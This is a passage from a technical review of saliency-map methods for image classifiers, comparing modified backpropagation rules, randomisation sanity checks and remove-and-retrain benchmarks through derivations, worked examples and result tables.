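Other modified backward passes lose the class for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. Several of its variants pass on only positive contributions. Let $h_i$ be the output of unit $i$ in the lower layer and $w_{ij}$ its weight into unit $j$ above. Under the $z^+$ rule, unit $i$ receives this fraction of what unit $j$ has:

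$$\frac{\max(0,\,w_{ij}h_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\,w_{kj}h_k)}$$

Each backward step therefore multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that a long product of such matrices approaches rank one. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, so it turns any signal $v$ into $(\gamma\cdot v)\,c$, a multiple of the fixed vector $c$. The choice of class then affects only the overall size of the map and possibly its sign.

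A two-unit example shows how quickly this happens. Let every backward step multiply by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and start with $(1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 1)$ for another:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

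Each step combines, with positive weights, vectors that already point in similar directions, so the angle between them can only shrink. If the upper-right entry is −1 instead, $A$ is a rotation combined with a stretch, and the two signals stay perpendicular at any depth.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. In Sixt and colleagues' simulations with random non-negative matrices of roughly the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns matched up to rounding error after seven steps. Convolutions slow convergence because signals at distant positions mix only through overlapping filters.

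### Which methods converge

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by replacing the signal at a late layer with two random Gaussian vectors, sending both back towards the input, and computing the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means that the layers above that one can no longer change the direction of the map. They tested a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images and five random vectors per image.

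| Method | What changes in the backward pass | Converges? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation BP, LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | Only positive contributions pass | Yes, by the theorem |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | Positive contributions get twice the weight of negative ones | Yes, as measured |
| PatternNet | Signal directions estimated from the data replace the weights | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | Weights multiplied by those directions | Yes, as measured |
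| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Negative or small signals drop out | Yes, as measured |
| DeepLIFT, LRP with the plain z rule | Both signs pass | No |

The converging methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. Raising the parameters to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier.

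The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because the weight matrices keep their negative entries and the ReLU applied to the signal makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible. If any set of rectified signals reconstructs roughly the same image, two random vectors will produce similar maps, and the measured similarity will be high even though no product of non-negative matrices is involved.

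Sixt and colleagues then compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. Converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem partly because standard datasets usually show one object per image, so a map that highlights that object looks right whether or not it depends on the class.

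### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the score at the input and the score at a baseline. In the version Sixt and colleagues analyse, it carries positive and negative contributions back as two separate signals. At a linear layer, each signal receives input from both, because a negative weight turns a positive contribution into a negative one. Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing as a check. The result was two independent chains, one with only positive weights and one with only negative weights, and both converged. (The product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries, so the second chain behaves like the first.)

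Repairs that restore negative values only near the output are less effective. One variant of LRP uses the plain z rule in the dense layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. Its maps change when the upper layers change, but on VGG-16 the signals from those layers can only brighten or dim whole regions and can't alter which details the map highlights within them.

In their table of failure modes, Sarpong and Commey link rule-modified backpropagation to failed sanity checks, citing guided backpropagation as the example. This link is too broad, since DeepLIFT also modifies the rule but doesn't fail the checks. The methods that fail remove negative contributions or give them too little weight.

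### Modified derivatives that stay close to the gradient

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that two methods with elaborate definitions amount to ordinary backpropagation with a different factor at each activation function $f$. The chain rule multiplies the signal by the derivative $f'(z)$. Replace that derivative with another function of the unit's values, run the backward pass as usual, and multiply the result by the input or by its displacement from the baseline:

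| Method | Factor at each unit | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| ε-LRP | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $\dfrac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$ | $x_i-x'_i$ |

$\bar z$ is the value the unit receives when the input is the baseline $x'$. The ε in ε-LRP is a small constant that prevents division by zero and is omitted from the table. Without it, ε-LRP is the plain z rule discussed above, which did not converge.

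For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$, like the derivative, is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. ε-LRP therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without max-pooling. If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, every $\bar z$ is zero and DeepLIFT gives the same map. Integrated gradients also gives this map under these conditions, for the reason given in the previous section.

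With a sigmoid, $f(0) = ½$, so the ratio $f(z)/z$ grows without limit near zero. At $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that in this case ε-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few features and produced meaningless maps.

DeepLIFT's factor is the average slope of $f$ between $\bar z$ and $z$, so DeepLIFT averages slopes unit by unit, while integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. With one hidden layer, the two methods agree exactly, because each unit's value moves from $\bar z$ to $z$ at a constant rate as the input moves along the line from the baseline, so both methods average the same slopes. In the small network with a bias of −½ on its second unit, that unit's value goes from −½ to ½ and its output from 0 to ½. Its factor is therefore ½, and DeepLIFT gives $(1, 1.5)$, the same as integrated gradients.

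With two hidden layers they can differ, because an average of products need not equal the product of the averages. Take

$$S(x) = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)-1\big)$$

at $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline. The unit that receives $x_1 - 1$ goes from −1 to 1, and so does the output unit, so both have a factor of ½. DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ an attribution of $2\cdot½\cdot½ = ½$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $1 \cdot ½ = ½$. On the line from the baseline, however, the output unit turns on only for the last third. The gradient there is $(1, 1)$, so integrated gradients gives $(⅔, ⅓)$. Both maps add up to the score of 1, but one treats the features as equal and the other ranks $x_1$ first.

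Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods on most of their networks. They recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation because it replaces many gradients with a single backward pass. The exception was networks that multiply units together, such as LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates). For $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, DeepLIFT in this form doesn't satisfy completeness.

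### Guided backpropagation among the first-order methods

Guided backpropagation is a first-order method by the criteria of Seo and colleagues, because it takes one backward pass and uses neither noise nor second derivatives. But unlike guided backpropagation, the other first-order methods distinguish the classes $S$ and $T$. Gradient × input, for example, gives $(0, 2)$ for $S$ and $(-4, 4)$ for $T$, as does integrated gradients with a zero baseline. SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which Seo and colleagues place in the higher-order group, also distinguish them. In how it depends on class, the gradient map is therefore more like SmoothGrad than guided backpropagation, even though the classification groups it with guided backpropagation.

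For a linear score, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also both return the gradient, because without ReLUs there is no step at which to discard a signal. The factors in the table by Ancona and colleagues depend only on the forward pass, whereas guided backpropagation's factor also depends on the sign of the incoming signal, so no choice of $f$ and baseline reproduces it.

### Pullbacks and transformers

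ReLU-based rules do not apply to transformers, which mostly use smooth activations such as GELU, along with normalisation and attention layers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* proposes a rule for these layers. Ignoring biases, we can write the output of many networks at an input $x$ as $W(x)\,x$, where the matrix $W$ depends on $x$. The pullback is the row of $W(x)$ for the class in question. Unlike the gradient, it does not account for how $W$ changes with $x$.

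For ReLU and max-pooling, the pullback and the derivative are identical. GELU computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, so the pullback multiplies the signal by $\Phi(z)$, while the derivative is $\Phi(z) + z\,\phi(z)$. At $z = -1$ these have opposite signs, 0.16 and −0.08. At activation functions, the pullback follows the same rule as ε-LRP, multiplying the signal by $f(z)/z$. GELU is zero at $z = 0$, which avoids the problem that Ancona and colleagues had with the sigmoid.

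For ReLU networks, the method softens the switch from $\mathbf 1[z>0]$ to something like $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls the softening. This is justified as an average over nearby inputs, assuming that units vary independently, much as SmoothDiff does. In the small network, setting $\tau = \sqrt2$ exactly reproduces the SmoothGrad maps for σ = 1, which are $(0.22, 1.74)$ for $S$ and $(-1.30, 3.26)$ for $T$. A modified backward pass can therefore smooth a gradient and still distinguish the classes, as long as it lets negative signals through. The method leaves attention and normalisation layers unchanged because independence is less plausible there.

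*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* tests the substitution on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, VGG and PVT, a vision transformer. It replaces gradients with pullbacks in four otherwise unchanged procedures, including SmoothGrad. The pullback version scored better in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. In another experiment, moving photographs without ostriches a few steps along the pullback for "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks. A guided map that hardly depends on the class could not do that. However, showing what would raise the ostrich score is different from ranking the pixels already in the photograph.

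The pullback also depends on which factors are treated as weights, not only on $S$. For the score $x_1x_2$, treating $x_1$ as a weight on $x_2$ gives the pullback $(0, x_1)$, while treating $x_2$ as a weight on $x_1$ gives $(x_2, 0)$. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$ either way. In an attention layer, the attention pattern is usually treated as the weight, so an image region that affects the score only by directing attention to other regions gets no credit from that layer.

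## Experiments that randomise the network or its labels

The theory predicts how replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers affects each map. As before, $S$ is the raw class score.

Take one hidden layer, $S = \sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{relu}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$, and replace only the output weights $a_k$ with independent Gaussian numbers of mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The same hidden units stay on. The gradient map is now the sum of $a_k w_k$ over those units, which averages to zero over random draws, so nothing pulls it towards the old map. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive $a_k$, whose average is not zero:

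$$\mathbb{E}[\text{guided map}] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{k\ \text{on}} w_k$$

The output weights affect only the scale of this average. Suppose a pixel feeds 100 active units, each with a weight of 1. Its gradient is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of $10s$, while its guided value is about $40s$, give or take $6s$. Guided maps should therefore change little when the upper layers become random.

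Gradient × input and integrated gradients should lose their signs but keep the outline of the image, because black pixels still get zero and bright pixels still tend to get large values. SmoothGrad and VarGrad should change, since they use only true gradients.

### The tests of 2018

In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues reset a network's weights to small random numbers and compared the saliency maps before and after. Their cascading test resets the top layer, then the top two, and so on down to the input. Another version resets one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. They used an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, resetting it in 17 steps, and trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2 per cent and the fully connected network reached 98.7 per cent.

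They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95 per cent. Such a network has memorised its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If a saliency map reflects the relation between images and labels, this network's map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one on signed and one on absolute values. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares means, variances and patterns within small windows. The HOG measure correlates the directions of edges in the two maps. As a calibration, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with Gaussian noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. They report the results for each method mostly as curves and example maps:

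| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided map, was as insensitive to random weights as guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues also tested an Inception-v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. For one X-ray, the guided maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

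These results match the predictions, but the paper's claim that some methods are independent of both the weights and the data is too strong, because guided maps changed with the labels. The measures also gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues count as passing. On Inception-v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation.

Even the plain gradient of a random network can show outlines from the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to an image, passes the result through ReLUs and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. That pattern is constant in a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the gradient map even though the network has learned nothing.

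### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues claimed that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for integrated gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from taking absolute values and counting black pixels.

With a black baseline, black pixels are zero in both maps. Suppose they make up a fraction $f$ of the image and the remaining values are positive and independent. Working out the ranks gives an expected Spearman correlation of about

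$$\frac{3f}{3f + (1-f)^2}$$

At $f = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.86, consistent with Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, which gave more than 0.8. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and at $f = 0.8$ the correlation is 0.98, even though the maps have nothing in common where the digit is.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. Most of the remaining correlation came from multiplying by the image, since multiplying the same digit by two random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. With signed values and all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero. Black pixels don't inflate the signed correlation because their zeros lie near the middle of the ranking.

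In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues responded by reporting both signed and absolute correlations. On Inception-v3, the signed curves for the gradient map, gradient × input and integrated gradients coincide, and they show that integrated gradients clearly depends on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues still have a point about how people use the maps, because someone who sees only absolute values could mistake a random network's map for a sensible explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display of attributions needs more work.

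### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

The choice of images may also cause a saliency method to fail these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it, so similar maps for the two networks could both be correct. This largely applies to photographs with one centred object too.

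They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use features that a random network would not single out. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its guided maps clearly differed from those of a random network. For another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy, and each one's maps highlighted the object it was trained to recognise.

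Yona and Greenfeld also placed pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes, and fine-tuned a ResNet18 to name the object from the first group, which it did with about 77 per cent accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, the fine-tuned network's gradient and guided maps highlighted only the espresso. Both methods highlighted both objects when the network had not yet been fine-tuned and when it had random weights.

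These example maps show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. This is consistent with the theory, since a guided map uses the network's filters and the pattern of active units. But the baboon is irrelevant to every class in this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a guided map would move from one object to the other if both were possible classes and a map were computed for each. According to the theory, guided backpropagation should have trouble in that case because it discards negative evidence.

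Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass on their tasks. A method passes if its map changes on any one task. An edge detector would fail because it ignores the network, but few methods that use the network at all would fail.

### What the lower layers preserve

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation does worse than the gradient map in tests that randomise the upper layers, but better in an experiment that blurs the highest-scoring patches. They argue that a faithful map needn't always change much under top-down randomisation.

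A partly randomised network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. For example, Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that LRP maps still gave little weight to a lake surface or grass.

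Strongly active units also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every output in the strong group is at least ten times every output in the weak group. The paper's Theorem 2 implies that, if the weights applied to these outputs are independent Gaussians, the weak group's contribution is larger in absolute size in at most about 6 per cent of random draws.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues reset one late convolution in ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, because a skip connection carries the signal past that layer. The LRP map hardly changed either, as it should when the network's output hardly changes.

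This argument explains some of the similarity in the cascading test, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation reflects how the network computes its score. By the end of the cascade every layer is random, yet guided maps still resemble the originals because a random convolutional network roughly reproduces the image. In the small two-unit network, the guided map also stays the same no matter how much a larger negative output weight changes the score.

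### Why noisy maps score well

Binder and colleagues have another objection, which concerns the similarity measures. For two maps $A$ and $B$, one factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, this factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. Random noise, which explains nothing, therefore gets the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for squared error.

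Partial noise has a similar effect. If each map is a fixed pattern plus independent noise whose variance is $r$ times that of the pattern, the correlation between two such maps is $1/(1+r)$. With $r = ¼$ it is 0.8, and with $r = 4$ it is 0.2. The noisier method appears much more sensitive to the weights, although neither method's pattern changes.

The network's weights completely determine a gradient map, including its erratic part. That part changes when the weights change, so the gradient legitimately passes a yes-or-no test of dependence on them. The size of the drop in similarity is still a poor measure of the map's quality. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they object to using similarity scores to rank methods that already pass the test.

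### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose a fix for each problem. Their Smooth test averages each method's maps over noisy copies of the input, usually 50, then compares the averages from the original and randomised networks. For the gradient map, this means comparing two SmoothGrad maps. They also randomise from the bottom layer upwards, which removes the trained features first.

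On ImageNet networks, averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably but hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP with the $z^+$ rule. This supports the objection about noise. But averaging reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Some noise may remain after averaging, though the results changed little beyond 50 copies.

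Their Efficient test compares only the original and the fully randomised network, and drops the similarity measure. It sorts a map's values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network's map}) - \xi(\text{original map})}{\xi(\text{original map})}$$

The score is based on the idea that a random network should have a more disordered explanation. Guided backpropagation scores better than the gradient map and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. But no method was best on all four combinations of dataset and network, and a purely random map did not always come last.

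The reversal doesn't show that guided backpropagation depends more on the weights. A histogram ignores where the values are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. Shuffling the weights of a linear score would make the gradient map highlight entirely different pixels, but the Efficient test would still give it zero. The entropy of a map that already looks like noise also can't rise much, so this test lowers the scores of noisy maps, whereas the original test raised them.

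Hedström and colleagues then checked how consistently each test behaves under small and large disturbances. Across 16 comparisons, the Efficient test was the most reliable in nine, the Smooth test in seven and the original test in none. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and many of the differences were small. They also report that every method they tried changed to some degree, so all of the methods pass the yes-or-no test.

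### Newer networks and transformers

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists guided backpropagation and deconvolution (DeconvNet) as failing, and attributes both results to Adebayo and colleagues. Of the two, the 2018 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues covered only guided backpropagation. The evidence on DeconvNet comes from Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues.

A recent test of SplitLRP, a variant of LRP that also modifies the backward pass, fits the earlier grouping. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that resetting the last three dense layers of VGG16 barely changed SplitLRP's maps as measured by rank correlation (about 1.00) and HOG similarity (about 0.99). SSIM, however, was only 0.45 to 0.56, so the apparent amount of change again depends on the measure.

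Most vision transformers have no ReLUs, so the gradient and guided backpropagation give identical maps, and the comparison between them cannot be repeated. The transformer experiments instead test integrated gradients, attention maps and methods designed for a particular network.

In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), fully randomising a vision transformer changed the integrated gradients maps more than those of any other method, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. The absolute values of two independent Gaussian maps have a cosine of about $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, so almost nothing of the original map may be left. The network's built-in explanation had a cosine of 0.963, but the rank correlation between its old and new maps was negative, and the top tenth of patches in each overlapped by 10.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

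Two unrelated maps can easily have a cosine this high. If both are positive everywhere and their values vary by about 20 per cent around the mean, their cosine is $1/(1 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.96$. The same caution applies to Gradient Attention Rollout and RISE, whose cosines stayed near 1 in that experiment even though their rankings also deteriorated.

Attention-based maps also change when the weights are randomised. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows example maps from DeiT-small that degrade as randomisation proceeds through its twelve blocks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that rank and Pearson correlations are low for the maps of a transformer called HiT. Each result concerns one new method, so they give little evidence about how the older methods group.

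Test designs address only part of the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps after randomising the whole network, so no trained lower layers remain, and omits SSIM because of the work by Binder and colleagues. But it keeps the rank correlation of absolute values, which noise can lower as easily as it lowers SSIM. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a test that resets ten randomly chosen layers, including in pretrained transformers. The test measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged.

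### Dependence without correctness

To pass a randomisation test, a map only has to change with the weights. A deliberately bad method could score each feature by $1/|G_i|$, the reciprocal of its absolute gradient. For a linear score with weights $(3, 1)$, it would give $(⅓, 1)$, which reverses the correct order of the features. Resetting the weights or shuffling the labels would still change this map as much as it changes the gradient. Detecting this kind of error requires either knowing which features matter, for example by planting a known error in the data, or measuring what happens when the features change.

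The tests also can't settle the dispute about higher-order derivatives, because the gradient map, SmoothGrad and VarGrad all depend on the weights, whatever order of derivative they are thought to reflect. A large change in VarGrad after randomisation would be equally compatible with second derivatives, kinks near the input, and ordinary variation among first derivatives.

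## Experiments that remove the highest-scored pixels

Removal tests are meant to check whether a map ranks pixels correctly, which randomisation tests can't do. They rank the pixels of each image by a map, replace the top fraction with a neutral value such as the average colour, and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. Accuracy should fall faster with a better map.

### With and without retraining

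The fastest version runs the original network on the altered images. This tests the network that the map explains, but that network was not trained on images with many pixels greyed out and may misclassify them for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues therefore alter the training and test images in the same way and train a new network from scratch. They call this benchmark ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

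Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent. Missing information therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the drop, and the unfamiliar look of the images accounts for most of the rest.

But retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network can use cues that the old one ignored. Hooker and colleagues' own validation example shows this. They generated 16 features as

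$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

where the label is whether $z$ is positive, η is a nuisance variable, and only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero. Then they removed the 12 uninformative features first, which should be the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to go, and they count this in favour of ROAR.

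However, the original least-squares model uses the other 12 features. They contain the nuisance term $d\eta$, so the model gives them nonzero weights to cancel that term. Removing them breaks the original model, but a retrained model can cancel the nuisance using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly measures where the class information is, but the version without retraining better shows what the original model relies on.

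### The ROAR results

Hooker and colleagues used three datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They used a ResNet-50 both to compute the maps and for retraining. They replaced the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels, and also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top pixels and replaces the rest. This produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

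They applied the noise-based formulas to the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, with 15 noisy copies per image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after removing the highest-scored 90 per cent of pixels, so lower is better. In the gradient rows, the last three columns are SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad.

| Dataset and base map | Single map | Mean | Mean of squares | Variance |
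|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap, gradient | 56.08 | 65.02 | 12.40 | 9.23 |
| Birdsnap, integrated gradients | 60.30 | 64.54 | 14.93 | 16.43 |
| Birdsnap, guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 47.71 | 5.21 | 5.20 |
| Food-101, gradient | 78.36 | 83.14 | 8.34 | 15.69 |
| Food-101, integrated gradients | 80.87 | 82.90 | 27.81 | 25.15 |
| Food-101, guided backpropagation | 75.69 | 69.19 | 24.95 | 23.88 |

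Accuracy after removal with a random ranking is 38.12 per cent on Birdsnap and 68.37 per cent on Food-101, compared with 66.65 and 84.54 per cent on unaltered images. The single maps and plain averages therefore all do worse than a random ranking. On ImageNet, a random ranking leaves accuracy at 63.53 per cent, while the single maps leave it at 66.75 (gradient), 68.20 (integrated gradients) and 70.38 per cent (guided backpropagation). The squared forms leave it between 11 and 29 per cent, and the variance forms between 10 and 25 per cent.

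How the noisy maps are combined matters far more than which base map is used. Plain averaging makes the gradient and integrated gradients worse and helps only guided backpropagation. On Food-101, results group by combination method only after much of the image is removed. With 10 per cent of pixels removed, accuracy is 79.29 per cent for SmoothGrad-squared and 80.66 per cent for a random ranking. With 70 per cent removed, it is 38.88 per cent for SmoothGrad-squared and 72.98 per cent for the random ranking.

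### Both ends of a signed ranking

The single maps and plain averages keep their signs in this comparison, so their most negative pixels rank last and are the ones left after 90 per cent are removed. A signed ranking therefore leaves many important pixels in place, because a large negative gradient in a photograph can matter as much as a large positive one.

The opposite test lets us check this. Here is the accuracy on Birdsnap when only a tenth of the pixels remain, taken from either end of the ranking:

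| Map | Top tenth kept | Bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient map | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 |

Models retrained on only the highest-scored or only the lowest-scored pixels from SmoothGrad reach nearly the full accuracy of 66.65 per cent. When the highest-scored pixels are kept, SmoothGrad gives accuracy more than nine points above SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues did not rely on this keeping test because it separates the methods less well than ROAR, but on Birdsnap it also ranks them differently. SmoothGrad's poor ROAR score is therefore weak evidence that it misses the important pixels.

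They also squared the single maps, which ranks the pixels as absolute values would. All three then did slightly better than a random ranking. Guided backpropagation gained the most, 8.43 points with 90 per cent of pixels removed. Losing the sign therefore explains why the scores move from worse than chance to slightly better, but not why SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad do much better still.

This gain also shows that a map can score better without being more informative. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that processing a finished map, without using the network again, cannot add information. Squaring a single map is this kind of processing, and it improves the score even though it discards the sign. The theorem doesn't apply to SmoothGrad-squared, which can't be computed from the SmoothGrad map because it needs the gradient of each noisy copy.

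### Variance, sampling error and spatial spread

SmoothGrad-squared is the sum of the squared SmoothGrad map and VarGrad. In ROAR, VarGrad alone does at least as well as this sum in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and base map at 90 per cent removal, so the squared SmoothGrad map can be dropped. Hooker and colleagues add that for many images the square of the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, so SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad should be similar.

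That might look like evidence for higher-order derivatives, since VarGrad's Taylor series contains nothing else. But a simpler account fits the same results. Suppose a pixel's gradient at each noisy copy is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero, and its standard deviation is 2 for an important pixel and 1 for an unimportant one. Then the chance of ranking the important pixel higher is:

| Ranking by | Chance of the correct order |
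|---|---|
| Gradient | 50% |
| SmoothGrad, 15 copies | 50% |
| Squared gradient | 70% |
| Squared SmoothGrad, 15 copies | 70% |
| SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad, 15 copies | over 99% |

In this model, importance is how steep the score tends to be near the image. A single squared gradient is a very noisy estimate of that steepness, and averaging 15 squares makes it reliable. Averaging the gradients before squaring doesn't help, because positive and negative values cancel. When the mean gradient is zero, typical steepness and variance are the same quantity, so ROAR can't distinguish them. Ranking by the absolute value of SmoothGrad would be a useful check on the model, but Hooker and colleagues report squared versions only of the single maps.

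A third possible explanation is how widely the removed pixels are spread. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can often infer a missing pixel from those around it. Even when a random 90% of a 224 × 224 image is removed, about 5,000 scattered pixels remain, as many as in a 71 × 71 thumbnail. Removing one solid region destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues observed that removing the pixels scored highest by SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the pixels scored highest by the other methods are spread across the image.

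*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) offers some support for this explanation. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse by construction, was among the best methods, and integrated gradients did poorly. But Grad-CAM might also find better pixels. ROAR's controls are a random ranking and an edge filter, and neither removes solid regions. Moving each VarGrad mask to a random position in the image and retraining would isolate the effect of shape. If accuracy still fell sharply, much of VarGrad's advantage would come from removing connected regions, whatever they contain.

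### Class information in the shape of the holes

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this weakness while using ROAR on CIFAR-100, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses it in detail. For example, if the class is whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map scores highest removes the object but leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network still gets the answer right from the position of the hole, so the map scores badly.

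Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask of removed pixels, $x'$ for the altered image and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

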